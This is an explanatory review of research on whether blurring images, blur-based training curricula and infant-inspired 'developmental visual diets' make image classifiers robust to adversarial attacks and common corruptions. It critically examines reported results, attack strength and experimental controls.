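Suppose a system blurs every image before classifying it, including at test time. To have the same effect on the classifier as it would without the blur, a perturbation at f = 0.25 has to be about 140 times stronger, but one at f = 0.05 has to be only 22% stronger. The filter therefore pushes the attacker towards low frequencies. PGD concentrates on these frequencies automatically, because blur is a smooth operation with an exact gradient, and the gradient that reaches the original pixels is itself blurred.

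Training can also undo part of the protection. At f = 0.1, the blur leaves 45% of a pattern's strength. If that pattern helps to identify cats, a network trained with the blur in place can roughly double the relevant weights, which makes it about as sensitive to the pattern as it would be without the blur.

Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks behind a filter with a sharp frequency cutoff. Accuracy on images with Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 89%, but accuracy on images with fog fell from 90% to 82% and clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. The experiment tested common corruptions, so these results don't measure resistance to attack.

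*Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a fixed blur under attack on large pretrained vision models. It reduces each colour to a few levels by dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the result. With three levels, accuracy was 79.55% under an attack called SIA and 77.33% under the most damaging version that took the defence into account. With blur alone, accuracy fell by a similar amount, 2.4 points, when the attacker knew about the blur. These losses are surprisingly small, because attackers can differentiate a blur exactly. SIA is not weak in general, since it reduced accuracy to 6.42% with eight colour levels and no blur, but it may be poorly suited to finding low-frequency perturbations. Other image-cleaning defences had similar results until someone wrote a better attack, so these figures are best read as upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

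### Blur during training only

If a network trains on blurred images but classifies sharp ones, nothing filters the images it classifies. Any protection has to come from the weights, and training on blurred images does little to constrain how the weights respond to fine detail.

Suppose blur replaces both pixels in the two-pixel classifier's input with their average, m. The weights (4, −3) then give a score of 4m − 3m = m, the same as the weights (0.5, 0.5), which means both sets fit the blurred training images equally well. But on a sharp image, an attacker who lowers the first pixel by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 reduces the score by 0.21 with the first set of weights and doesn't change it with the second. If the training also includes sharp images, fine detail does affect the weights, but ordinary training then encourages the network to use any detail that predicts the class, including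 the faint patterns that attackers exploit.

Training on blurred images reliably improves accuracy on such images. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) found that standard networks did much worse on blurred photographs, and that fine-tuning on a mix that included blurred images recovered much of the lost accuracy.

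Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared several ways of using blur when training AlexNet to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes. A network trained only on images blurred with σ = 4 pixels did well only at similar levels of blur. When they blurred a random half of each batch instead, the network handled a wide range of blur about as well as people did. Keeping this mix throughout training also worked better than starting with blurred images and ending with sharp ones.

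The improvement was narrow. The mixed training raised shape bias only slightly, and had little effect on it in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It also didn't help when grey squares covered parts of the picture, though people can still use the overall layout in that test.

Tolerance of blur did not even transfer well between classes. When Yoshihara and colleagues left out the blurred images for one of the 16 classes, the network recognised blurred images of that class 19% of the time, compared with 78% for the other classes. When they left out the blurred images for half the classes, accuracy on those classes fell to 5%, slightly below chance. They didn't report any adversarial attacks, so the study provides no direct evidence about robust accuracy. But if a network has to train on blurred images of a class to recognise them well, there is little reason to expect blur training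 to protect it from perturbations that look nothing like blur.

Results conflict on whether training on one kind of image damage helps with other kinds. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a transformer separately on three levels of blur and three levels of noise, with 10,000 ImageNet images for each. Training on either kind of damage helped on new images with the same kind but had little effect on the other. Despite the paper's title, the training images contained only random noise and ordinary blur, not adversarial examples, so its "adversarial" improvements are on common corruptions.

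Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found much broader benefits. They trained eight network designs from scratch on greyscale ImageNet images. In the "strong blur" version, a fifth of the images were sharp and the rest were blurred with σ of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. A "weak blur" version imitated the amount of blur in everyday human vision, and about 69% of its images were sharp. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 common corruptions, including several kinds of noise and JPEG compression. Strong blur did not help with fog, snow or low contrast, much like the noise augmentation that Yin and colleagues tested.

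Strong blur also raised shape bias above 60%, a much larger effect than Yoshihara and colleagues found. Full training with blur of up to 8 pixels probably changes a network more than brief fine-tuning or blur of at most 4 pixels. When Jang and Tong showed the networks striped patterns, the responses of units in the strong-blur networks peaked at lower frequencies than those of units in ordinary networks.

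### Blur-trained networks under attack

Jang and Tong also attacked their networks with 15 steps of PGD, so their study is one of the few direct tests of constant blur training. The table gives average accuracy over the eight designs. They reported no weak-blur figure for the ℓ∞ attack.

| Training images | ℓ∞ budget 0.001 | ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 13.61% | 4.47% |
| Weak blur | – | 7.14% |
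| Strong blur | 19.63% | 12.04% |

The baseline networks had the same designs and faced the same attack, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. The improvement was consistent enough across designs that chance is unlikely to explain it. Jang and Tong conclude that blur training makes networks more robust to both adversarial and random noise.

The budgets are tiny, however. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, roughly one-sixteenth of the standard ImageNet budget. An ordinary image file couldn't store changes this small, yet they made the strong-blur networks misclassify about 80% of images. The ℓ2 budget is larger than the 0.5 used for CIFAR-10, but spread over 224 by 224 pixels it amounts to about one grey level per pixel.

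A stronger attack may also have been possible, since the step size was as large as the whole ℓ∞ budget and Jang and Tong didn't use AutoAttack. It would probably lower the figures for all the networks, and the six-point advantage could shrink or grow.

The best adversarially trained ImageNet network keeps about 62% accuracy at 4/255, or four grey levels. A network that has already lost most of its accuracy at a quarter of a grey level would have almost none left at four. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the adversarially trained network is a much larger and newer design than most of those that Jang and Tong used, but the difference in perturbation size alone shows that the two methods resist perturbations of different scales.

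A preference for low frequencies may therefore accompany robustness without being enough to produce it. Adversarial training and blur training shift networks towards low frequencies in similar ways, but only adversarial training also penalises the network for every successful attack it finds. The difference between preferring low frequencies and resisting attacks in tests also matters for methods that blur some parts of an image more than others, as *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) does to imitate peripheral vision.

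## Does starting with blurred images and sharpening them help?

In a blur curriculum, the network trains first on heavily blurred images, which the developer sharpens in stages until they look normal. Supporters expect this to work better than mixing blurred images in throughout training, because the network has to learn broad shapes before it sees any fine detail. The idea comes from research on babies, whose eyesight is very poor at birth and takes years to mature.

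### A hypothesis about infant vision

Children born with cataracts in both eyes soon see fairly sharply if surgeons remove the cataracts years later, but they can have lasting trouble with faces, especially with judging how the features fit together. The usual explanation is that the brain needs to see faces during an early critical period. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggested that the children's first images were too sharp. A typical newborn's acuity is below 20/600, so it sees less detail from 20 feet away than an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. In their view, the brain learns from this blur to combine information across large areas of an image, which later helps with faces.

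The researchers tested the idea on a face-recognition network similar to AlexNet. They trained it on blurred faces (σ = 4 pixels) for 250 passes through the data, then on sharp faces for another 250. They trained other copies only on sharp faces, only on blurred faces, or on sharp faces and then blurred ones. The blurred-first network had the best overall accuracy on test faces that ranged from sharp to heavily blurred. Its filters covered larger areas and did not shrink when training switched to sharp images, according to a press release from the National Eye Institute, *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018). Pawan Sinha, the study's senior author, warned against treating networks as stand-ins for human vision, but suggested that training on degraded images first might improve image recognition in general.

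Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and got the same results, but interpreted them differently. On sharp faces, the blurred-first network was less accurate than the one trained only on sharp faces. It was more accurate overall because the test included blurred faces, which the other network had never seen. Katzhendler and Weinshall therefore added a network trained on sharp and blurred faces in random order, which was more accurate than the blurred-first network at every level of blur.

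Katzhendler and Weinshall then gave two networks the same 500 passes of mixed training, but first trained one of them on blurred images for 250 passes. That network did worse, despite the extra training. They also tested the original networks on shrunken faces, a more realistic model of seeing someone from far away, and the sharp-only network beat the blurred-first one at every size. The larger filters didn't help with new tasks either. When the researchers reused the networks' features to recognise unfamiliar faces, indoor scenes and flowers, the features from sharp-only training worked better.

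They conclude that the original experiment mainly shows the benefit of training on the range of resolutions used in the test. Their mixed control is strong evidence for this, at least in artificial networks, because it keeps the blurred images and removes only the blurred-to-sharp order.

### Does the benefit extend beyond faces?

Blur tolerance is even harder to keep when a network learns to recognise objects. According to Yoshihara and colleagues, Jang and Tong had found that blurred-to-sharp training gave lasting tolerance of blur for faces but not for objects. Yoshihara's group trained a network on objects while gradually reducing the blur, starting with σ at 4 pixels, lowering it by one every ten passes and ending with 20 passes on sharp images. The network was only slightly better on blurred images than one trained only on sharp images. *Potential role of developmental experience in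 the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a later paper that reviews this evidence, suggests a benefit from starting with blur "at least in the domain of face recognition".

Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, asked whether early blur has a different benefit, helping a network to learn everyday categories such as "dog" and "truck", whose members tend to have similar outlines. They trained a ResNet-50 on more than 500 such categories, starting with σ at 5 pixels and removing the blur over the first 50 passes. They repeated each version ten times.

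With greyscale images, networks that started with blur became more accurate than those trained only on sharp images. The advantage remained after all the networks had trained further on sharp ImageNet pictures. With colour images, early blur made little difference, and the colour networks were more accurate overall. The benefit was also less apparent when Jinsi and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of the weight updates during training. They suggest the schedule may have made learning so efficient that there was little left to improve. Early blur may therefore help most when something else limits the network. Their experiments measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

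### Early blur can do lasting harm

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, had reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with cataracts. They shrank CIFAR-10 images to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which destroys small details. They trained a network on these images for some number of passes, then on normal images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high as normal.

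The effect of blurring depended on its timing as well as its duration. Achille and colleagues blurred the training images for 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and had little or no effect when it began later. Turning the early images upside down or scrambling their labels did no lasting damage. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them. Their explanation is that noise contains no information about photographs, while blurred photographs teach the network that images have no fine structure.

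They traced the effect to the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on them. Its total is

tr(F) = E‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

Here w stands for the weights, x is a training image, and y is a label drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities p. The total is large if small changes to the weights would change the predictions a lot. In ordinary training, it rises quickly and then falls, and the network is most vulnerable to blur near the peak. Early blur makes the network depend more on its last layers and less on the middle ones, which normally process medium-sized details. The network can reorganise if the blur ends early enough, but if it continues past the critical period, the middle layers remain underdeveloped.

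The effect also appeared in a ResNet, in a network without convolutions trained on MNIST, and with a constant learning rate. A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), used networks with two input pathways and temporarily blurred the images sent to one pathway. The networks never fully learned to combine the two inputs, even after further training on normal images.

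### How could early blur protect a finished network?

The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows how starting with blurred images can delay vulnerability to attack without preventing it. Suppose its weights start at 0.1 and −0.1, and blur replaces both pixels with their average. The two weights then get identical updates, so they might rise to 0.6 and 0.4, but the difference between them stays at 0.2. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can lower the score by only 0.03. Once the images are sharp, ordinary training can still push the weights to 4 and −3, which lets the same attacker lower the score by 0.21.

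The protection will last only if something stops the network from later learning to use fine detail. The loss of flexibility that Achille and colleagues found could do this, but it would also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, where fine detail helps. Developers can instead keep some blurred images in the later stages, but then any benefit may come from the continued blur rather than the order of training.

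### The Visual Acuity Curriculum

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, propose a schedule that does keep some blurred images. Their Visual Acuity Curriculum works as follows:

1. Set aside the first 20% of training for blurred images.
2. Choose the starting blur according to the size of the images. Raj and colleagues use σ = 2 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 8 for images of 224 by 224 pixels.
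3. Halve σ at each stage until it reaches 1, and make each stage about twice as long as the one before.
4. Use sharp images as the main input for the remaining 80% of training.
5. In every stage after the first, also replay the earlier blur levels. The chance of picking a level is proportional to the length of its stage.

For 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the blurred period is 40 passes. Dividing it in the ratio 1 to 2 gives 13 passes at σ = 2 and 27 at σ = 1, which leaves 160 passes for the sharp stage. The replay rule then gives these proportions:

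| Passes | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14–40 | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 41–200 | 6.5% | 13.5% | 80% |

One in five images is therefore still blurred in the final pass. Over the whole run, about 16% of the images are blurred at σ = 2, 20% are blurred at σ = 1, and 64% are sharp.

The method takes only about 1% longer than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with common corruptions, it lowered a ResNet-18's average error from 25.03% to 18.78%, but it raised the network's error on clean images from 5.24% to 6.92%. The benefit depended heavily on the network. Corruption error fell by 8.3 points for a ResNet-56 but by only 0.6 for a ConvNeXt, a newer design. For a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, corruption error fell by 2.8 points while clean error rose by 5.0.

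Raj and colleagues note that the test images don't include Gaussian blur, but they do include other kinds of blur, such as defocus. The network also improved on noise, snow and frost, so it didn't just learn to handle blur. It did worse than the ordinary network on changes to brightness and contrast.

Raj and colleagues' results are largely compatible with those of Achille and colleagues, although Raj and colleagues present them as a challenge to the critical-period account. Their schedule ends the main blurred period after 40 passes, at the lower end of the range where Achille and colleagues began to see severe damage. It uses the stronger blur alone for only 13 passes. Clean accuracy still fell, and Raj and colleagues accept that the critical-period account holds for this measure. Their disagreement with Achille and colleagues is about whether the loss is worth the better performance on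 corrupted images.

### How much does the order matter?

Raj and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several other ways to find out which parts of the schedule help, but their comparisons did not include attacks.

| Training | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| Equal stages: 20 passes at σ = 2, 20 at σ = 1 | 7.07% | 17.99% |
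| Fixed σ = 2, with fewer blurred images over time | 6.33% | 20.28% |
| 20% blurred images throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| 20 passes at σ = 2, then sharp only, no replay | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Reversed: sharp first, then more and more blur | 14.95% | 35.98% |
| All images blurred at σ = 2 | 67.67% | 68.16% |

Mixing in 20% blurred images at random lowers corruption error by 6.58 points, about 94% of the 7.02-point reduction from the full curriculum, and loses less clean accuracy. The 0.44-point difference could easily be chance. In Raj and colleagues' main results, averaged over three runs, the curriculum has a corruption error of 18.78% on the same dataset and network design, which is worse than the 18.02% for random mixing.

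Even a reliable difference between these two methods wouldn't show that the order of the images caused it, because the curriculum blurs about 36% of its images, at two strengths, while the constant version blurs 20%. The comparison lacks a control network trained on the curriculum's mix in random order throughout, with 16% of images at σ = 2, 20% at σ = 1 and the rest sharp. The reversed schedule can't replace this control, because its network trains mainly on heavily blurred images for 160 of 200 passes and is then tested on sharp ones.

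The version without replay is hard to interpret too. It loses almost all of the improvement on corrupted images, which suggests replay is essential, but it also skips the stage at σ = 1. Its clean error of 20.21% is surprisingly high for a network trained for 180 passes on sharp images. Achille and colleagues saw damage on that scale only after much longer periods of blur. Raj and colleagues blame forgetting, but forgetting how to classify blurred images would not explain so many errors on sharp ones.

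### Infant-like training without labels

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) included a shuffled control in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR. They used self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels, for example by matching altered versions of the same picture. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's features to see what the network had learned.

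Their training imitates three aspects of infant vision. Images go from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour, and the network learns to represent neighbouring video frames similarly, since they usually show the same object. An earlier version of the paper, Cai, Nunna and colleagues (2025), gives the blur schedule, in which σ falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0 pixels in stages of 10, 6, 6, 3 and 5 passes. The shuffled control draws images from all five stages at random.

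Cai and colleagues measured corruption error relative to AlexNet's, which is set at 100. In one set of networks trained on videos of objects, the grey-to-colour schedule scored 84.4, against 87.3 for shuffled images and 95.2 for the reverse order. The blurred-to-sharp schedule also beat its shuffled and reversed versions. Combining all three parts gave a score of 72.3.

They then used the combined schedule for the first 30% of a longer training run. The rest was standard self-supervised training that kept the rule about neighbouring frames. The training images came from a camera worn by a young child. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then relative corruption error, on 15 ImageNet classes. SimCLR and DINO are self-supervised learning methods.

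| Network | Infant-like order | Shuffled | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 64.1% / 71.4 | 62.8% / 80.4 | 64.0% / 77.3 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 75.5% / 63.9 | 72.5% / 73.3 | 73.3% / 71.5 |
| DINO, transformer | 65.6% / 69.8 | 62.9% / 77.3 | 68.0% / 69.8 |
| DINO, ResNet | 76.3% / 66.5 | 66.8% / 88.7 | 74.7% / 78.4 |

This is better evidence that order matters than Raj and colleagues' results, since the infant-like schedule beats the shuffled one in every row. But the shuffled networks also did worse on corrupted images than those with standard training, so the shuffling itself may have disrupted learning. In another experiment, with 50 classes of objects, a shuffled DINO transformer had only 12.1% clean accuracy, while the infant-like and standard versions both had at least 80%. Because the shuffled version failed to learn the task, beating it is weak evidence that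 the infant-like order helps. For SimCLR, the researchers also lowered a training setting called the temperature from stage to stage, which makes it harder to attribute any benefit to the images alone.

Evidence that the networks relied more on shape was mixed. Infant-like training produced a higher shape bias than standard training in three of the four pairs and an equal one in the fourth, but the test covered only three classes. On black silhouettes, the SimCLR ResNet got 46.7% right after infant-like training and 56.7% after standard training.

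Cai and colleagues also report that Fisher information rose and fell during infant-like training, much as the density of connections does in a monkey's developing visual cortex. With shuffled images, it only fell. But Achille and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in ordinary networks trained on sharp images from the start, so the pattern isn't specific to infant-like training.

The benchmark has ten datasets, covering common corruptions, shape, silhouettes and judgements of depth. It includes no adversarial attacks. When Cai and colleagues call their networks robust, they mean robust to corruptions and to new kinds of images.

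### Blur curricula under attack

Raj and colleagues tested the Visual Acuity Curriculum against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the standard limit. For comparison, they tested Curriculum by Smoothing, which blurs the network's internal signals instead of the images.

Sinha, Garg and Larochelle (2020) introduced that method in *Curriculum by Smoothing* because an untrained network's random weights make its early signals noisy. They put a Gaussian filter after every convolutional layer, with σ starting at 1 and shrinking by 10% every five passes through the training data. After 50 passes σ is about 0.35, and after 100 it is about 0.12, when the filter has almost no effect. In their tests, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 90.2%. But 87.1% is low for this kind of network. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Raj and colleagues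 trained reached 94.57%, and smoothing lowered that slightly, to 94.21%.

The table shows Raj and colleagues' attack results for a ResNet-18, including combinations with other training methods. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, and AutoAugment applies a learned set of image changes. Raj and colleagues don't say whether the success rate counts images the network misclassified before the attack. The last column is calculated assuming it doesn't.

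| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.43% | 24.60% | 54.31% | 43.2% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 17.58% | 50.37% | 46.3% |
| Curriculum by Smoothing | 5.79% | 27.87% | 46.23% | 50.7% |
| MixUp | 4.40% | 19.00% | 68.01% | 30.6% |
| MixUp and acuity curriculum | 5.68% | 18.66% | 57.89% | 39.7% |
| AutoAugment | 4.78% | 18.21% | 52.82% | 44.9% |
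| AutoAugment and acuity curriculum | 6.07% | 15.04% | 45.79% | 50.9% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 6.24% | 16.29% | 21.01% | 74.1% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training and acuity curriculum | 9.01% | 15.82% | 21.36% | 71.6% |

The acuity curriculum lowers the attack success rate by about four points, or raises robust accuracy by three or four points, depending on which images the success rate is calculated over. Curriculum by Smoothing gains about twice as much but does worse than ordinary training on common corruptions. MixUp makes fewer errors than ordinary training on corrupted images but more under attack, so corruption results can't substitute for attack results here.

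The figure for the ordinary network is the most doubtful in the table, because PGD failed on almost half of its images even though the network had no defence. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) attacked an ordinary network of the same design on CIFAR-100 with ten steps of PGD. At 2/255, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 1.7%, so the attack succeeded on about 98% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Even at 1/255, it succeeded on about 82% of them.

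CIFAR-100 has more classes, many of them similar, so networks trained on it are probably easier to fool. That may explain some of the gap, but 54% is still suspiciously low. Raj and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the step size, and the attack may have stopped too soon. Or the budget may have applied to rescaled pixels. Developers often divide CIFAR-10's colour values by about a quarter before the network processes them, and on that scale 2/255 is only about half a grey level.

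If the attack was too weak, a stronger one could reduce the accuracy of both the ordinary and blur-trained networks to nearly zero. If the perturbation budget was really half a grey level, the improvement may be real but would be little evidence of robustness to larger changes. Running AutoAttack at several budgets, with the pixel scale stated, would distinguish these cases.

Methods unrelated to vision also bring small improvements at tiny budgets. Wei and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At 1/255, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 13.6% to as much as 28.3%, and clean accuracy rose too. At 2/255, robust accuracy was only 6.5%, compared with about 31% to 52% for adversarially trained networks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial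 Training*, found a similar gap under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Robust accuracy was 3.4% with ordinary training, 25.4% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 57.5% with ℓ2 adversarial training.

Raj and colleagues say that their curriculum complements other methods. Their results under their own attack support this for MixUp and AutoAugment, but not for adversarial training. Adding the curriculum to adversarial training barely changed the attack success rate, from 21.01% to 21.36%, and raised clean error from 6.24% to 9.01%. Because the network classified fewer images correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points.

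Adversarial training alone also had lower clean error, corruption error and attack success than the curriculum alone. The curriculum's remaining advantage is that it needs hardly any extra computation.

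## Does imitating infant acuity, contrast and colour vision help?

Newborns have blurry vision and struggle to tell colours apart or pick out faint patterns. Their sensitivity to contrast takes longer to mature than their sharpness of vision. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitate all three limits in a training schedule they call the developmental visual diet (DVD), described in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They report that networks trained this way rely on shape almost as much as humans do, classify damaged images more accurately and are more resistant to attacks. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A human-inspired pipeline could enhance the training of computer vision models*.

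### How the diet changes the images

Lu and colleagues gathered published measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. Each pass through the training data corresponds to an age, and they use the curves to decide how much to degrade the images at that age. Testing always uses the original images.

To imitate poor acuity, they apply Gaussian blur with a width of

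σ = 4 × (w/100) × (20/600)/x

where w is the width of the image in pixels and x is acuity written as a fraction, so 20/20 vision is 1. For an image 224 pixels wide, a newborn's acuity of 20/600 gives a σ of about 9 pixels. That leaves only 2% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. At 20/100, σ is 1.5, and at 20/20 it is 0.3, which hardly changes the picture. The blur shrinks gradually, whereas earlier blur curricula lowered it in a few jumps.

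The contrast step uses a Fourier transform to split the image into wave patterns of different frequencies and directions. It deletes every pattern whose power (the square of its strength) is below a threshold T, and rebuilds the image from the rest:

T = β · P · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest component, which in an ordinary image is the average brightness. C is contrast sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at age t in months. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ is the age in months after which the threshold falls faster.

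In a grey image with an average brightness of 120 and β set to 0.0001, a wave pattern survives at C = 0 only if it makes the brightness rise and fall by at least 2.4 grey levels around the average. When C reaches 0.75, this minimum is 1.2 grey levels, as long as t is still below λ. The threshold deletes faint patterns whether they are fine or coarse, though most faint patterns in photographs are fine. Blur instead weakens all fine patterns, including high-contrast ones.

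The colour step blends each image with a greyscale copy:

new image = (1 − S) × greyscale + S × original

S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. A reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 80 and 80 has a grey value of about 116. When S is 0.25, the pixel's values become 137, 107 and 107, which is a grey with a slight red tint.

### Shape bias and accuracy

The pace of development matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues tried several paces and contrast settings on mini-ecoset, which has 280,000 photographs, and found that settings that produced more shape bias tended to produce lower accuracy. They picked three versions: DVD-P for performance, DVD-S for shape, and DVD-B for a balance of the two. They then trained new networks on the full ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes, without adjusting the settings again. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s.

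| Training | Months of age per pass | Passes to reach age 25 | Shape bias, mini-ecoset | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 32% | 34% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 73% | 70% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 82% | 83% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 94% | 90% |

On ecoset, DVD-P also raised clean accuracy from 62.99% to 65.03%, while DVD-B lowered it by 4.3 points to about 58.7%. Adults choose the shape about 96% of the time on this test, so DVD-S comes close to human behaviour on this one measure.

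The shape result looks solid, because it held on ImageNet, in eight other network designs and under two methods of training without labels. The ordinary network is also a reasonable baseline, because its training images already included some random blurring and greyscale conversion. The exact size of the gain is less certain. These figures are medians over 16 classes, and an earlier conference abstract, *Getting into Shape* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), reports a shape bias of 45% for the ordinary ecoset network.

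A second test used scenes whose contents form a larger shape, such as a forest whose trees make the outline of a cat. DVD-S named the shape in 36.21% of these images, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.32% for one trained on pictures repainted in other styles. Training on repainted pictures had given that network a high score on the usual shape-bias test, so a high score there doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an outline in a new setting.

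It also beat some general-purpose AI models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, though that comparison is weaker. Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to look for the shape, but the prompt they print only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a model that named the scene was following its instructions.

On severely damaged images, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under problems such as heavy compression and missing pixels. As Gaussian blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly in line with that of human viewers.

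### Results under attack

The white-box tests used FGSM, PGD and the fast gradient method (FGM), which is the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM. FGM takes one step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length:

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂

In the two-pixel example, with ε at 0.04, this gives the same (−0.032, +0.024) change that just reached the boundary. Lu and colleagues ran each attack at five budgets and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives accuracy at the largest budget.

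| Attack | Budget | Ordinary training | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| PGD | ℓ∞ 0.001 | 11% | 39% |
| FGM | ℓ2 0.3 | 13% | 32% |

Higher clean accuracy can't explain these large differences, because DVD-B is slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. If the attacked networks had the clean accuracies reported for ecoset, PGD succeeded on about 83% of the images that the ordinary network had classified correctly and about 34% of those that DVD-B had classified correctly.

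There is also no obvious reason to suspect gradient masking, since training on the diet produces an ordinary ResNet-50 with no random step or rounding to obstruct a gradient attack. The paper doesn't give the number or size of the PGD steps, which would normally be a serious omission. It probably matters less here because the loss is close to linear over such short distances, and a single step already causes most of the drop in accuracy.

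Jang and Tong tested their blur-trained networks with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.001. Training with constant strong blur raised accuracy under PGD by 6 points, compared with 28 for DVD-B. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and network designs, but the diet seems to improve robustness considerably more than blur alone.

### A quarter of one grey level

The main problem is that the perturbations are very small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, or about one-sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget. The smallest budget that Lu and colleagues tested, 0.0001, is about one-fortieth of a grey level.

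They don't state the pixel scale, but they list 0.001 alongside 1/255 and 4/255 as budgets for adversarial training, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. If the budgets applied to rescaled pixels, the perturbations would be even smaller, at about 0.06 grey levels.

A change of a quarter of a grey level is lost when an image is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, which stores only whole numbers. If FGSM raises a colour value from 120 to 120.255, saving the image rounds it back to 120. The same happens to every other value, so the saved file is identical to the original. An attacker who has to submit such files therefore can't carry out the FGSM and PGD attacks in the table.

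The ℓ2 budget of 0.3 is similarly small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image, it changes each value by about 0.2 grey levels. FGM changes values with large gradients more, so a few changes might remain after rounding, but most would not. Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget ten times as large for their ImageNet animal images.

Tests at such budgets are still useful because they measure how steeply the loss rises right next to an image, and the diet clearly makes that slope gentler. But a network with a gentler slope can still fail at slightly larger changes. Suppose the diet tripled the size of the change needed to cause an error on each image. A network that used to lose nearly all its accuracy at one grey level would then lose it at three, and would still have almost none at four.

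The published results don't show how far DVD-B's accuracy falls at attack budgets above 0.001. Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero, which is the usual check on an attack, would have shown this and also tested the attack.

### Random noise as a black-box attack

Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to three "black-box attacks" that add Gaussian noise, uniform noise or impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. At the highest strength, DVD-B was about 1.5 times as accurate as the ordinary network under Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under impulse noise.

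These are tests of common corruptions, because no attacker is searching for a harmful change. *Getting into Shape*, an earlier paper by the same group, claimed that the diet gave "much enhanced robustness to a variety of adversarial attacks", but the only attacks in its abstract were Gaussian and uniform noise, which are also common corruptions.

The two kinds of test use very different strengths, up to 100 for the noise and up to 0.3 for FGM. If both are ℓ2 lengths on the same scale, the strongest noise is more than 300 times as long as the strongest FGM perturbation and changes a typical colour value by about 66 grey levels.

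### The comparison with adversarial training

Lu and colleagues compared the diet with adversarial training as well as with an undefended network. For adversarial training, they used PGD examples at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255, and the resulting networks did well against the white-box attacks. DVD-B did better on random noise, with about twice their accuracy under the strongest impulse noise. It was also as good or better on most common corruptions, though not on JPEG compression. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computing time as training with the diet.

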